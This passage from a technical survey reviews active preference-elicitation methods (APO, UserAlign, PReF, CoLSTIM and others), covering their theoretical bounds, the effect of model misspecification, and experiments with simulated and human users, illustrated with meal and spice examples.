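The proof resembles the one for MULOG. The pair the system finally gets wrong was never more uncertain than the pairs it asked about, so its uncertainty is at most their average. The bound for an earlier method by Mehta and colleagues had a factor of κ instead of √κ. That method chose one response carefully and the other at random, which often produces a comparison with a predictable answer.

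In the example with 10,000 prompts, κ is about 100 million. Ignoring constants, the bound drops below the loss of 9.2 only after about 30 billion questions, although two questions are enough. The example shows that random prompts can fail, but APO's theorem does not explain why APO would succeed on it.

Das and colleagues believe that the √κ is unavoidable because they measure loss in utility. The later result for GINOP casts doubt on this, because recommending a random option from GINOP's past rounds loses only d/√T + κd³/T in utility on average. The leading term therefore does not need √κ when the system can compare any two options in a single pool. The question remains open for many prompts, because the system cannot compare responses across prompts.

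### Choosing a whole set of questions

APO needs an answer before it can choose its next question. Optimal design avoids this wait by choosing many questions at once. A common criterion, D-optimality, maximizes the determinant of V, the plain sum of z zᵀ over the questions. For the four meals, the D-optimal design compares curry with chicken and wings with stew equally often.

This design does not depend on the slopes, which the system does not know in advance. The best division for finding the curry was 70% to 30%. With an even split, the system needs about 16% more questions to estimate the curry's lead with the same precision, but this is worthwhile because it can hand over the whole questionnaire at once. Fixing the questions in advance also allows the use of the sharper confidence theorem of Jun and colleagues.

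*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends such designs to longer lists. The system has L questions, each with a list of K possible answers, and a person either scores or ranks the answers to the questions it selects. The aim is to rank every list correctly within a fixed budget. The paper bounds the prediction error and the ranking loss of its method, Dope. It states near-optimality as a belief but doesn't prove it, so there is no proven minimum budget to compare the method against.

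A design can also select questions in batches. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. Asking a person after every round would require their constant attention, so the algorithm first collects many pairs of trajectories, then uses a D-optimal design to choose which pairs to ask about.

Selecting pairs jointly matters because the most uncertain ones may all be alike. The practical version of APO takes the pairs with the highest individual uncertainty and updates V only after the batch. If the pool contains ten near-copies of one uncertain pair, a batch of ten could contain only those copies. A D-optimal design would spread its questions across different directions, because repeating a direction adds less and less to the determinant.

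### Deciding when to ask

Some systems have to make many choices for a person but can ask about only a few of them. Suppose two of the four meals are available each day. The system either serves one of them or lets the person choose, which counts as a question. It should ask only when it can't yet rule out a serious mistake.

Two lemmas that Bae and Lee use for their pilot set give a query count for such a rule. The first is a confidence bound showing that, with high probability, the error in any utility difference z·θ is at most β√(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V includes a small starting matrix and β is of order κ√d. The second limits the number of questions asked for which zᵀV⁻¹z exceeds a threshold τ to 2d/τ times a logarithm of T.

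If the system asks whenever the error bound is at least Δ, then τ is Δ²/β² and the number of questions is of order

κ²d²/Δ².

The bound depends on the number of days only through logarithms. In the meal example, Δ is 1.5, because any two meals either tie or differ by at least that much. With 95% confidence, over a million daily choices, the system asks at most about 145,000 questions and never serves the worse of the two meals on the other days. For ten million choices, the limit rises only to about 207,000. This is still far too many questions for one person, mainly because β contains κ.

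This rule requires knowing Δ. If Δ is unknown, the system can instead ask whenever its interval for the difference includes zero. The limit for pairs that differ by at least 1.5 then becomes four times as high. The system will also probably keep asking about wings and stew forever, because they are tied. A tolerance ε, like the one in UserAlign, solves this problem.

According to Das and colleagues, a 2024 method by Ji, He and Gu chooses which responses to compare but does not choose the prompts. It therefore cannot collect a comparison on the odd prompt among 10,000 until someone sends that prompt.

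## What the proofs assume, and what is left when an assumption fails

Nearly all the proofs so far assume that the person answers yes to question z with probability μ(z·θ*), whatever happened earlier in the interview, and that θ* never changes. This requires linear utility, known features, logistic noise, one person with stable tastes, and answers that do not influence each other. Most of the bounds also need an upper limit on the length of θ*.

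The convergence proofs assume that the probability of a yes is μ(z·θ*), so each answer equals μ(z·θ*) plus noise with mean zero. If the true probability is different, the answer also contains a bias equal to the true probability minus μ(z·θ*). After n questions, the noise adds up to only about √n because the terms partly cancel, but the biases can add up to a multiple of n. The information matrix H also grows like n, so dividing by it shrinks the noise towards zero but leaves the bias in the estimate.

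### A taste for medium spice

Suppose a dish comes with spice level s of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's utilities for the three versions are 0, 1 and 0. A linear utility θs is highest at one end of the scale unless θ is zero, so no θ ranks the medium dish first.

The person picks medium over either of the others 73% of the time and splits evenly between mild and hot. If the system asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted weight is zero, because the terms in the equation for the maximum likelihood estimate sum to zero at θ = 0. Medium against mild contributes 0.5 × 0.231, hot against medium contributes 0.5 × (−0.231), and hot against mild contributes nothing. A weight of zero means that the three dishes are equally good, and more questions only narrow the confidence interval around that estimate. The standard error is 0.16 after 100 answers to each pair and 0.016 after 10,000.

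UserAlign would not ask about the medium dish, because unless its estimate is exactly zero, the dish it ranks highest and the strongest rival are the mild and hot ones. The person has no preference between those two, so the confidence set in the version with the guarantee shrinks towards zero. The system then stops and reports mild or hot as within ε of the best, although the medium dish is better by 1.

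Adding spice squared as a second feature fixes the model. The utility 4s − 4s² equals 0, 1 and 0 at s = 0, 1/2 and 1, so θ* = (4, −4), and all the earlier results apply again with d = 2. This fix works because the designer knew which feature was missing. A designer who doesn't know could add every square and every product of two features, but that turns 2 features into 5, and 64 into 2,144. With 64 original features, a regret bound of order d√T grows by a factor of 33.5.

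### Kernels and general classes of utility

Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, replace the list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two options are. They assume that the person's utility belongs to the space of functions the kernel generates, and that its norm in that space, which measures how large and uneven the utility is, is at most B. B plays the same role as S does for linear utilities. In the version where each answer concerns a single option, the penalised estimate is a weighted sum of similarity functions, one centred on each option shown, so the computer has to find only one number per answer, even though the space may have infinitely many dimensions.

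For the spice example, take the kernel exp(−(s − s′)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades as spice levels differ. With ℓ = 0.25, a single bump of height 1.16 at medium spice puts the medium dish ahead by 1, and its norm is also 1.16. With ℓ = 1, the three dishes are nearly alike under the kernel, and a single bump would need a height and norm of 8.5 to give the same lead. In the confidence theorem for single options, κ covers all utilities up to B, so raising B from 1.16 to 8.5 raises κ from 5.5 to about 5,000. The designer no longer has to guess the right features but still has to guess how smooth the person's tastes are.

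Their method picks each pair through a game in which one player chooses an option to maximise the lower confidence bound on its lead, and the other chooses the competitor that minimises that bound. The regret is of order γ_T√T, where γ_T replaces the number of features and measures how much could be learned about the utility from T answers. This regret bound is useful only if γ_T grows more slowly than √T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report the same regret bound with an extra factor of κ², which they say a later method by Kayal and colleagues removes.

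GINOP, their own method, accepts any class of utility functions, provided that the class contains the person's true utility and all its values lie between −S and S. To measure how hard a class is to learn, they use an eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest list of pairs in which each new pair can still be informative, because some function in the class nearly matches the true utility on all the earlier pairs but differs from it on the new one. For utilities of the form θs, one pair settles everything. For arbitrary utilities on three spice levels, it takes two. (These counts ignore the tolerance in the definition, which adds a logarithm.)

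Their version of the eluder dimension is "locally sensitive": it multiplies the squared difference on the new pair by the slope of the logistic curve at that pair. An error about a pair whose answer is almost certain therefore has little weight. Bakhtiari and colleagues had shown that the usual global version has to grow with κ. The leading term of the regret is the square root of the product of T, the eluder dimension, and the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover the class closely. For linear utilities, the dimension and the logarithm are both of order d, which gives the familiar d√T.

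The constants are much worse than for linear utilities. For a class of 1,000 candidate functions with S = 3 and δ = 0.05, the threshold for leaving the confidence set is about 4,900 after 40 answers, compared with 80 for the likelihood set that UserAlign uses with two features. One answer adds at most 6 to a function's loss, so no function can leave the set before about the 850th answer.

### Ranking with no features at all

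Any utility on a finite pool is linear if each option has its own feature, but then there are as many features as options. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2018) studies this situation without a noise model. Each pair of the n options has one fixed answer, which may be a mistake and may contradict the others. The goal is to find an order that disagrees with as few of these answers as possible.

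The method starts from a rough order produced by the sorting algorithm quicksort, which needs about n log n questions. It improves this order using samples of further comparisons, then divides the options into consecutive blocks. Within the large blocks, the answers are so contradictory that every order disagrees with many of them, so a random sample of pairs is enough to compare orders. For pairs in different blocks, the method infers the answer from the order of the blocks. A standard learning algorithm then finishes the ranking. The total number of questions is n times a power of log n and log(1/ε). The final ranking has at most 1 + ε times as many disagreements with the answers as the ranking the same algorithm would have produced from all n(n − 1)/2 answers.

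Uniformly random questions can be far less efficient. Ailon shows that the usual sampling argument requires on the order of n² such questions, essentially every pair, to guarantee that options end up, on average, within a fixed number of places of their correct position.

Assuming linear utility reduces the number of answers needed to identify a person's preference order. Twenty meals have 20! possible orders, so identifying one takes at least 62 yes/no answers, even if the person makes no mistakes. With two known features, turning the preference vector through a full circle reverses each of the 190 pairs twice, so at most 380 orders are possible, and nine well-chosen questions can identify the right one. For 1,000 options, the number of answers needed falls from 8,530 without features to 20 with two.

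### Features learned from other people

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, gets its features from earlier users' answers. These answers form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, with a 1 where the person chose the first response. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the table of utility differences behind these answers is the product of two smaller tables, one with J weights per person and one with J features per pair. Most cells in the table of answers are empty, and each filled cell contains one noisy answer.

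Fitting both tables is much harder than fitting one. When the features are fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so any local maximum is also a global one. When the features and weights are both unknown, the log-likelihood depends on their product and has many local maxima, so the result depends on the starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a singular value decomposition, which finds the product of two smaller tables that is closest to the 0/1 table, and refine it by maximum likelihood. The decomposition is useful only as a starting point because it approximates choice probabilities instead of utilities.

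The factorization of utility into features and weights is not unique. Doubling every feature of the meals and halving θ* leaves the curry's utility at 1.5. But S falls from 3 to 1.5, and the length of the longest comparison vector grows from 1 to 2, which violates the proofs' condition that lengths be at most 1. A penalty on long weight vectors also leads to a different estimate under each scaling. κ stays the same because it depends only on utility differences.

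The lemmas behind PReF assume that training has already fixed the features and that z is exact. An error in a learned feature adds a bias to every answer that involves it. A feature can also be missing. If nobody in the first group cares about salt, their answers provide no information about it, and no weight vector can represent the preferences of a later user who does care. The guarantee therefore holds only for a new user whose utility is linear in the features learned from the first group's answers.

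Pădurean and colleagues avoid this training step by taking features from existing text and image models. These features are known exactly, but the person's utility still has to be linear in them.

### When the noise is not logistic

*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) allows any known, symmetric distribution function F in place of the logistic curve. This covers Thurstone's Gaussian model and exponential noise, which gives a curve with a sharper bend at zero. The paper's algorithm, CoLSTIM, adds random noise to each option's estimated utility, with more noise where the estimate is less certain. It then picks the option with the highest total and pairs it with its toughest competitor. The regret is of order d√T log T if the slope of F stays above a positive minimum and the available options cover every direction.

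For other curves, Bengs and colleagues compute the estimate from the same equation as in the logistic case, with F in place of μ. This still makes sense because the equation holds in expectation at the true vector whenever F is correct. For yes/no answers, the result is the maximum likelihood estimate only when the curve is logistic, though they also describe it that way for the Gaussian and exponential cases.

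Self-concordance with a constant of 1 does not carry over to the standard normal curve. Between utility differences of 2 and 3, the slope of the logistic curve falls by a factor of 2.3, while the slope of the standard normal curve falls by a factor of 12. CoLSTIM's guarantee therefore uses the smallest slope everywhere. The width of its confidence bounds scales with the inverse of this slope, and the length of its initial random phase scales with the inverse squared.

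A wrong F is more serious than an inconvenient one. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, so the probability of a yes is the standard normal distribution function evaluated at z·θ*, and let θ* = (2.4, 1). The system asks only about the comparison vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gets yes 99.2% and 84.1% of the time. A logistic fit turns these shares into weights of 4.80 and 1.67, which exaggerates the first feature relative to the second. For two meals that differ by (0.5, −1.3), the true utility difference is −0.1, but the fitted difference is +0.23. The system therefore ranks the wrong meal higher, and more answers to the same two questions will not change that.

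In simulations by Bengs and colleagues with 50 options and ten features, CoLSTIM still performed well with a wrong F. It did about as well when it assumed Gaussian noise but the answers were logistic, and its performance was slightly worse and more variable when the true variance was five times the assumed one. The setup may have helped, since the simulations drew the feature vectors evenly from all directions. If comparison vectors have no preferred direction, the best fit points along θ* by symmetry, so a wrong F changes only its length.

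Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, do not require the noise distribution to be known. They assume that every option's utility receives independent noise from the same distribution, that the logarithm of its density is concave (which excludes heavy tails), and that its variance is at most a known V. An option that is better by ε then wins a comparison with probability at least

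½ + ½ min(2/3, ε/√(6V)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the noise on each option has variance π²/6. For ε = 0.5, this formula guarantees a probability of 58.0%, while the true probability is 62.2%. The guaranteed margin over 50% is therefore about two thirds of the true margin. The number of answers needed grows as the inverse square of the margin, so not knowing the noise requires about 2.4 times as many answers.

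The result is a ranking that can misplace two options only if their utilities differ by less than ε. The method uses no features and does not estimate θ*. Each answer is a complete ranking of the pool. For the four meals, with ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, its stopping rule needs about 11,000 answers.

If the person names only the winner, the task is harder because the system has to wait for the worst options to win. In the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options, the roast chicken would win about once in 30 rounds. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that the smallest winning probability in the pool limits every method that uses this kind of answer.

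### Answers without noise

If a person always picks the option with higher utility, a yes to question z means that z·θ* is at least zero, which rules out half of all directions. Each further answer cuts the remaining set with another plane through the origin, and such a person's answers never rule out the true vector.

UserAlign's shortcut adds these cuts to its likelihood set. The guarantee for noisy answers requires θ* to stay in the set, but after the cuts it stays only if every answer favoured the better option. The probability that every answer does so is the product of μ(|z·θ*|) over all the questions. For ten answers to all be right with 95% probability, each has to be right 99.5% of the time, which requires utility differences of about 5.3. UserAlign's questions compare strong rivals, so the differences are often much smaller.

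Suppose the first question about the four meals is curry against roast chicken, and the person picks the chicken by mistake, which happens 4.7% of the time. Every remaining vector now ranks the chicken at least as high as the curry, so the curry can no longer win. If the system next compares chicken with wings and the person correctly picks the wings, all the remaining vectors rank the wings first. The interview ends after two questions with the wings, which are 1.5 worse than the curry. The system never repeats the first question, because it treats that answer as settled.

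If the person makes no mistake, the system then compares the curry with the wings and with the stew, and reports the curry after three questions. The probability of three correct answers is 0.953 × 0.818 × 0.818, or 64%. The version with the 95% guarantee needed roughly 650 questions for the same pool.

Pădurean and colleagues also cover the case in which no vector agrees with all the answers, by reducing the set to the maximum likelihood estimate. No rival can beat the favourite under that single vector, so the interview ends immediately, even though contradictory answers suggest that the estimate is less reliable than assumed.

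### Limits set in advance

If the length bound S is too small, θ* lies outside the confidence set from the start and the coverage guarantee no longer holds, though the ranking may still be right. In the spice example with the squared feature, θ* = (4, −4) has length 5.7, so S = 3 excludes it. A fit restricted to length 3 still ranks the medium dish first, but estimates its lead over the other two as between 0.5 and 0.6 when the true lead is 1.

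If S is set too large, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. For the meals, doubling S from 3 to 6 raises the threshold of UserAlign's likelihood set after 40 answers only from about 80 to 110. But the same change raises κ from 22 to 405, which lengthens the RAGE-GLM burn-in from about 10,000 questions to about 180,000. When it is unknown how consistently someone chooses, overestimating S therefore does less harm to a method whose threshold depends on S than to one whose burn-in depends on κ.

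### One person, stable tastes

Answers from a group of people who each follow the Bradley–Terry model do not generally follow it when combined. Suppose half the group shares the tastes of the person in the meal example and the other half picks at random. The group then prefers curry to wings 66% of the time, and wings to chicken equally often. Each preference has odds of 1.93 to 1, so the model predicts odds of 3.7 to 1 for curry over chicken, but the actual odds are 2.7 to 1.

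Pooling a group's answers can also hide its disagreement completely. If half of the members like spice and the other half dislike it equally strongly, every comparison between spice levels splits evenly and the fitted weight is zero. The fitted weight is also zero for someone who doesn't care about spice and for the person who prefers medium. These cases can be told apart only by looking at individual answers. For example, the person who prefers medium chooses it over mild 73% of the time, while the fitted probability is 50%. Checking this requires repeated answers to the same pair or answers grouped by person, so PReF keeps each user's identity in its training data and estimates a separate weight vector for each user.

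The same problem arises when someone tires of spice halfway through an interview, because the estimate combines their earlier and later tastes into one they never had. The proofs assume a fixed θ*, so they don't cover this case. Pădurean and colleagues restrict their method to short sessions about a single task, where they expect preferences to be clear and stable.

### Answers that do not influence each other

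The martingale argument behind adaptive confidence sets allows earlier answers to affect which question comes next, but not how the person responds to it. The argument fails if the person remembers their previous choice and repeats it. Suppose someone picks the wings over the stew once, at random, and then gives the same answer 19 more times to be consistent. Treating these as 20 independent answers, the system calculates a standard error of 0.45 for the utility difference at a tie. But it has only the information of one answer, for which the standard error is 2. It would also conclude that the person strongly prefers wings.

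This matters most for methods that repeat questions often. The four meals form only six pairs, so RAGE-GLM's 41,000 questions average nearly 7,000 per pair. If each pair has one fixed answer, the system can learn at most six answers from this pool. Linear utility helps with larger pools, since answers to different pairs still provide information about the same d weights. Even so, 20 meals give at most 190 separate answers.

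Ailon's result holds in this situation because it doesn't rely on averaging repeated answers. The order it finds fits the answers the person would give about every pair almost as well as any order can. But those answers can include mistakes, so the order may not match the person's underlying utilities.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the true probability of each choice, without assuming that any utilities exist. They show that the expected loss of a Bradley–Terry fit equals a constant plus a multiple of

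the average over pairs of KL(true probability, fitted probability),

where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. With enough answers, the fit therefore converges to the closest model in the chosen family. If some model in the family matches the true probabilities, the fit recovers them for every pair that the data contain. Otherwise the remaining divergence never disappears. In the spice example with equal numbers of questions, it is 0.111 for each of the two pairs that include the medium dish.

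Because of the weighting, the choice of questions can determine the result. Suppose the system asks the person who likes medium spice to compare medium with mild 80% of the time and hot with medium 20% of the time. The best linear fit then has θ = 1.14, and the system recommends the hot dish. If the proportions are reversed, θ becomes −1.14 and the system recommends the mild one. The person's preferences are the same in both cases, and neither dish is their favourite.

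A model can fit the answers to the questions asked and still make this kind of error. For example, a person might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. If the system asks only about the first two pairs, the Bradley–Terry model fits the answers perfectly. It then predicts that the person would choose A over C 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1), but they choose C 80% of the time.

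Pukdee and colleagues also give an exact condition for the model to hold. There must be a positive function h such that, for any two options A and B, the frequency with which A beats B in the data divided by the frequency with which B beats A equals h(A)/h(B). This holds, for example, if every winner is drawn from one distribution and every loser is drawn independently from another. The fitted score of an option is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. If the curry makes up 60% of the winners and 10% of the losers, its score is log 6, or 1.79.

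This can happen when developers build a dataset by pairing responses from a good generator with responses from a bad one. The Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, but the scores describe the two generators and need not reflect any person's utilities.

The theorem assumes that the pairs come from a fixed distribution. An adaptive method changes that distribution as it learns, so when the model is wrong, the vector it converges to can depend on the person's early answers. A method that concentrates its questions on the apparent favourites will fit the person's choices among those options most closely. If it dropped the true favourite early because the model could not represent that preference, as happened with the medium dish, later questions will not correct the error.

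## Experiments with simulated users

A simulated user can answer thousands of questions, and there are two ways to build one. One is to pick a θ* and answer yes to question z with probability μ(z·θ*). All the assumptions then hold, so the experiment shows how far the constants in a bound exceed what a method needs. The other is to have a language model read a description of a person and answer as that person might. This user has no θ*, its preferences may not be linear in the features, and its answers may not follow the logistic curve, so the experiment can also test the assumptions.

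### Users who follow the logistic model

The lower bound for simple regret came from a pool in which nearly every answer is yes. Liu and colleagues simulated such a pool, and a second one with added options that are bad to recommend but informative to ask about. The original pool has eight features and 128 options, one for each combination of seven either/or choices. The best option gets a yes about 98% of the time, so κ_best is 57. The second pool adds 14 "probes" with utilities near zero, where the logistic curve is about 14 times as steep as at the best option. In 100 runs of up to 10,000 questions, Liu and colleagues counted how many questions each method needed to reduce simple regret to 0.01, a threshold that allows one of the seven choices to be wrong, but not two.

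MULOG and THATS reached the threshold within a few hundred questions in most runs with the probes, but needed several thousand without them. Thompson sampling, a low-regret method that mostly shows options estimated to be good, improved less and more erratically because it doesn't prioritize the probes. Uniform random selection picks a probe only about 10% of the time, so it also helped less.

The theorem for MULOG gives only a weak bound for interviews of this length, because its second term is so large. If the constant in the leading rate, d/√(κ_best T), were 1, regret would reach 0.01 after about 11,000 questions. In the simulations it took several thousand, which suggests that the constant is modest and that the second term greatly overstates the loss. However, the code replaced both methods' confidence sets with approximations centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, so the runs test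 the rules for choosing questions but not the guarantees.

Zhao and Jun also had to change their algorithm to run it. They simulated 100 comparison vectors with 15 features and a θ* of length 1. For δ = 0.05, the burn-in required by their proof would take about 6.5 million answers. The version they ran has a burn-in of 75 answers and reuses all its answers, which the confidence theorem does not allow.

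Sixty of the 100 pairs are easy, with comparison vectors of length 1 and utility differences between 0.61 and 1. The other 40 have vectors of length 0.15 and differences below 0.1. After 10,048 and 20,000 answers, Zhao and Jun counted the pairs whose estimated difference exceeded its estimated margin of error. Their algorithm averaged more such pairs over 50 runs than any of the five baselines, which included random questions, a D-optimal design and APO.

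The worst baseline always asked about the pair with the smallest estimated difference. These pairs are the hardest to settle, but their comparison vectors are so short that one answer gives only about a fortieth as much information as an answer about an easy pair. The vectors also share one direction apart from θ*, so the baseline learned little about the other directions. The experiment design avoids this problem by asking the questions whose answers give the most information about the hard pairs, even if those questions are about other pairs. The measure of success resembles the algorithm's own rule for dropping a pair, so it may favour the experiment design. It also does not check whether the predicted preference is correct.

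### Noisy and consistent diners

Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign on the two-feature meals with two types of simulated user. Noisy users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, while consistent users always choose the meal with the higher utility. The experiments used ten questions, such as what to cook for dinner, each with a pool of 20 suggestions from GPT-4o and three random preference vectors of length 3. Success was measured by the win rate, the probability that the user prefers the chosen suggestion to GPT-4o's default suggestion.

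The main baseline asks about random pairs, then recommends the user's favourite according to a maximum likelihood estimate of their preferences. UserAlign uses the same estimator, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the questions are chosen. For both types of user, UserAlign reached a high win rate with fewer questions than either this baseline or its own variant with provable guarantees.

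The result for noisy users is more surprising, since UserAlign's shortcut discards θ* after a single wrong answer. One explanation for the result is that wrong answers are most common when two meals are nearly tied, and choosing the worse one then loses little utility. If two meals differ in utility by u, the expected loss is u times the probability of an error, and this product is never more than 0.28. A wrong answer also doesn't affect the win rate if the final suggestion is still well ahead of the default, so the win rate doesn't reflect many failures to find the best meal.

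### Do the intervals cover the truth?

Simulations can also show how often a confidence interval contains the true value. The normal approximation does badly in short interviews. Suppose the person with θ* = (1.8, 2.4) answers "curry or roast chicken?" 20 times, and the system uses the approximation to compute a 90% interval for the utility difference from these answers alone. The interval contains the true difference of 3 in only about 55% of interviews. The estimate diverges in another 38%, and the interval misses the true difference in the remaining 7%.

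A Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over preferences, so its estimate stays finite. If the simulated users are drawn from that prior and choose according to the model the method assumes, exact Bayesian intervals have the stated coverage on average by definition. Testing coverage on such users therefore checks only the method's approximations. The intervals could still be wrong for people whose choices don't follow the model. Average coverage is also a much weaker guarantee than that of a confidence set, which must hold in every round and for every θ*.

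### PReF with role-played users

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on users simulated by GPT-4o. Their Attributes dataset has 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring concise and formal responses. The traits come from seven opposing pairs. Each user chose the better response in each of the same 100 pairs, and GPT-4o received each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first response.

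The second dataset starts from PRISM, a collection of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world. To learn shared features, PReF needs different users to judge the same responses, which PRISM's participants did not do. GPT-4o therefore simulated their answers based on their descriptions of themselves. Each pair of responses received 50 simulated answers, for a total of about 110,000, or 3% of all possible combinations of user and pair.

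In both datasets, the test users and test pairs were new. The first measure of success was the AUC, the probability that the system gives a higher score to a pair where the user chose the first response than to a pair where the user chose the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The second measure was how often a language model playing the user preferred a personalized response to an ordinary one.

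With fewer than ten answers per user, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than that of a single reward model trained on all users. Its win rate was about 10% higher on PRISM and more than 25% higher on Attributes. A separate model trained for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF, because it cannot learn about the features from other users' choices.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared questions chosen by PReF with random ones. Fifteen answers to chosen questions gave the same performance as more than 40 answers to random questions, or about 2.7 times as many. This ratio comes only from experiments, since their lemmas do not bound the number of questions.

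The experiments compared PReF with two other personalization methods on the same dataset. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) summarizes a user's answers as a hidden vector and feeds it to the reward model. Pluralistic Alignment (PAL) represents a user as a point and scores a response by its distance from that point.

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
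| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

Shenfeld and colleagues call these percentages AUC in the text and win rates in the caption, so it is unclear which they are. The 95% margins of error are about two points, so PReF and VPL are indistinguishable after five answers, but PReF is clearly ahead after 20.

On PRISM, responses that followed the instructions participants had written for their own chatbots beat ordinary responses 61.9% of the time. PReF won 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. This suggests that a few choices can reveal more than a written request, at least when the same kind of simulated user makes the choices and judges the result.

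#### How many features?

More features can describe tastes more precisely, but each adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user on PRISM, the AUC improved little beyond six features. The singular values of the table of answers, which measure how much each additional feature could explain, also levelled off at about six. A designer could therefore choose the number of features from the training data without testing each possibility.

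Six features may not be enough for real people. GPT-4o generated the answers from short profiles, so it may have reduced varied tastes to a few broad habits. The Attributes data make the problem easier still. Each user is a combination of traits from seven pairs, and GPT-4o also wrote the responses to display those traits, so a utility with about seven features should fit almost by construction. PReF recovered some of these pairs, such as formal versus informal and concise versus elaborate, which shows that the training method can find such features when they exist.

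### UserAlign's personas

Pădurean and colleagues also tested UserAlign on users played by GPT-4o-mini, each with a short persona description. Three of the four tests used ten questions with three personas each, and the fourth used 100 questions from the Domain Specific Preference (DSP) dataset. The pools held 20 texts with 64 features each or 40 images with 512 features each. Every method ran five times for each combination of question and persona.

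The table shows win rates against the default response. UserAlign used a tolerance of ε = 0, and the random-question baseline used about the same number of questions.

| Test | UserAlign's questions | UserAlign | Random questions | Provable variant, 199 questions | Random response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 19.1 | 98.7% | 90.0% | 84.7% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 20.7 | 100% | 85.3% | 76.7% | 58.7% |
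| DSP | 21.1 | 96.3% | 81.6% | 72.5% | 51.7% |
| Images | 49.3 | 94.7% | 84.0% | 59.3% | 40.7% |

The baseline did not close the gap even after 199 random questions, when it won 93.3% of the time on food and 84.5% on DSP. With ε = 0.5, UserAlign won 84.8% of the time on DSP after an average of five questions, while the baseline needed about 150 to match that. Choosing questions helped more here than in PReF's test, partly because UserAlign needs to find only one good response and can ignore most of the pool.

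The published standard errors, such as 0.9 points for UserAlign on food, were calculated as if all the runs were independent. But each combination of persona and question was run five times, so the true standard errors could be up to about twice as large. Most of the differences in the table are too large to be explained by errors of that size.

#### Why the provable variant does so badly

The provable variant discards a preference vector only when its loss exceeds the minimum by more than the threshold β_t. With 64 features, S = 3 and δ = 0.05, β_t is never below 660. One answer adds at most log(1 + e³) = 3.05 to the loss of a vector of length at most 3, so 199 answers add at most 607. The variant therefore cannot discard any such vector within the limit of 199 questions, whatever the persona answers. It could discard its first vector after about 440 answers at the earliest, or about 3,450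 with 512 features.

While the set still contains every vector of length at most 3, the strongest rival is the response whose features are farthest from the favourite's, so the variant keeps asking about the same pair until its favourite changes. Repeating a question adds little when the user gives the same answer each time. This probably explains why, in all four tests, the variant did worse after 199 questions than random questions did after five.

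The practical version's shortcut works no matter how large β_t is. The likelihood threshold therefore did not speed up UserAlign in these tests, and all the elimination came from assuming that answers contain no noise.

#### What temperature zero makes easy

That assumption suits these personas. Pădurean and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, where a language model always picks its most likely output, so the same question should get the same answer every time. The persona never makes a random mistake, which removes the shortcut's usual risk. In the logistic model, a user who never varies corresponds to a θ* of infinite length. By contrast, a person who picks the better of two options 82% of the time, as the diner does for curry against wings, would answer 19 such questions correctly in a row only about 2% of the time.

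A consistent user also makes the problem easy for much simpler methods. A knockout compares two responses, keeps the winner, and compares it with the next response until none are left. It needs no features. With a pool of 20, it finds the favourite of any user with a consistent ranking after 19 questions. UserAlign with ε = 0 needed 19 to 21 questions for a pool of that size, and 49 for the 40 images, where a knockout needs 39. The baselines did not include a knockout.

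With 64 features, any ordering of 20 responses usually matches some preference vector. The features therefore don't help predict the result of an unseen comparison, and the system can establish that the favourite beats a rival only if a chain of answers connects the two. Connecting 20 different responses takes at least 19 answers, though a few interviews can be shorter, for example when a pool contains duplicates. These tests can also hardly detect a failure of linear utility, because a linear utility over 64 features can produce almost any consistent ranking of such a small pool.

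Features start to help when the system accepts a tolerance ε. If θ* has length at most 3, responses with similar features must have similar utilities, so the system can skip some comparisons. With ε = 0.5, UserAlign needed only 11.4 questions on average for food, and its suggestion won every time.

Pădurean and colleagues also tested UserAlign on a pool of 1,000 food responses, where a full knockout would be impractical. It won 90.7% of the time after ten questions and 96.7% after 20, compared with 76.0% and 82.7% for random questions. Here 64 features cannot fit every possible ranking, so the test does depend on whether they capture the personas' tastes.

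A random response from this pool won 52% of the time, so a method can score well without finding the best one. If a persona prefers half of the pool to the default, a knockout among 11 random responses takes ten questions and fails about once in 2,000 interviews. If the persona prefers a tenth of the pool, the same knockout succeeds 69% of the time. The average win rates do not show whether UserAlign would beat this simple method, because they do not include the share of the pool that each persona prefers to the default.

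## Experiments with people

Pădurean and colleagues also tested UserAlign on 960 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant answered questions from either UserAlign or the baseline that asks about random pairs. Half read a short persona description and chose as that persona would, while the other half followed their own tastes. The topic was either food or image generation, which made eight groups of 120 people.

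As in the simulations, each pool held 20 texts or 40 images. The budget was 10 questions for texts and 20 for images. Each participant then compared the default response with three others, one at a time: the method's final choice, its choice halfway through, and a random response from the pool. Participants did not know which method they were using. A session took about seven and a half minutes and paid $1.80.

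The table shows how often participants preferred each response to the default. The last column gives UserAlign's advantage over random questions in percentage points, with a 95% interval calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | Random response | Random questions | UserAlign | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, persona | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% | 10.9 (1.6 to 20.2) |
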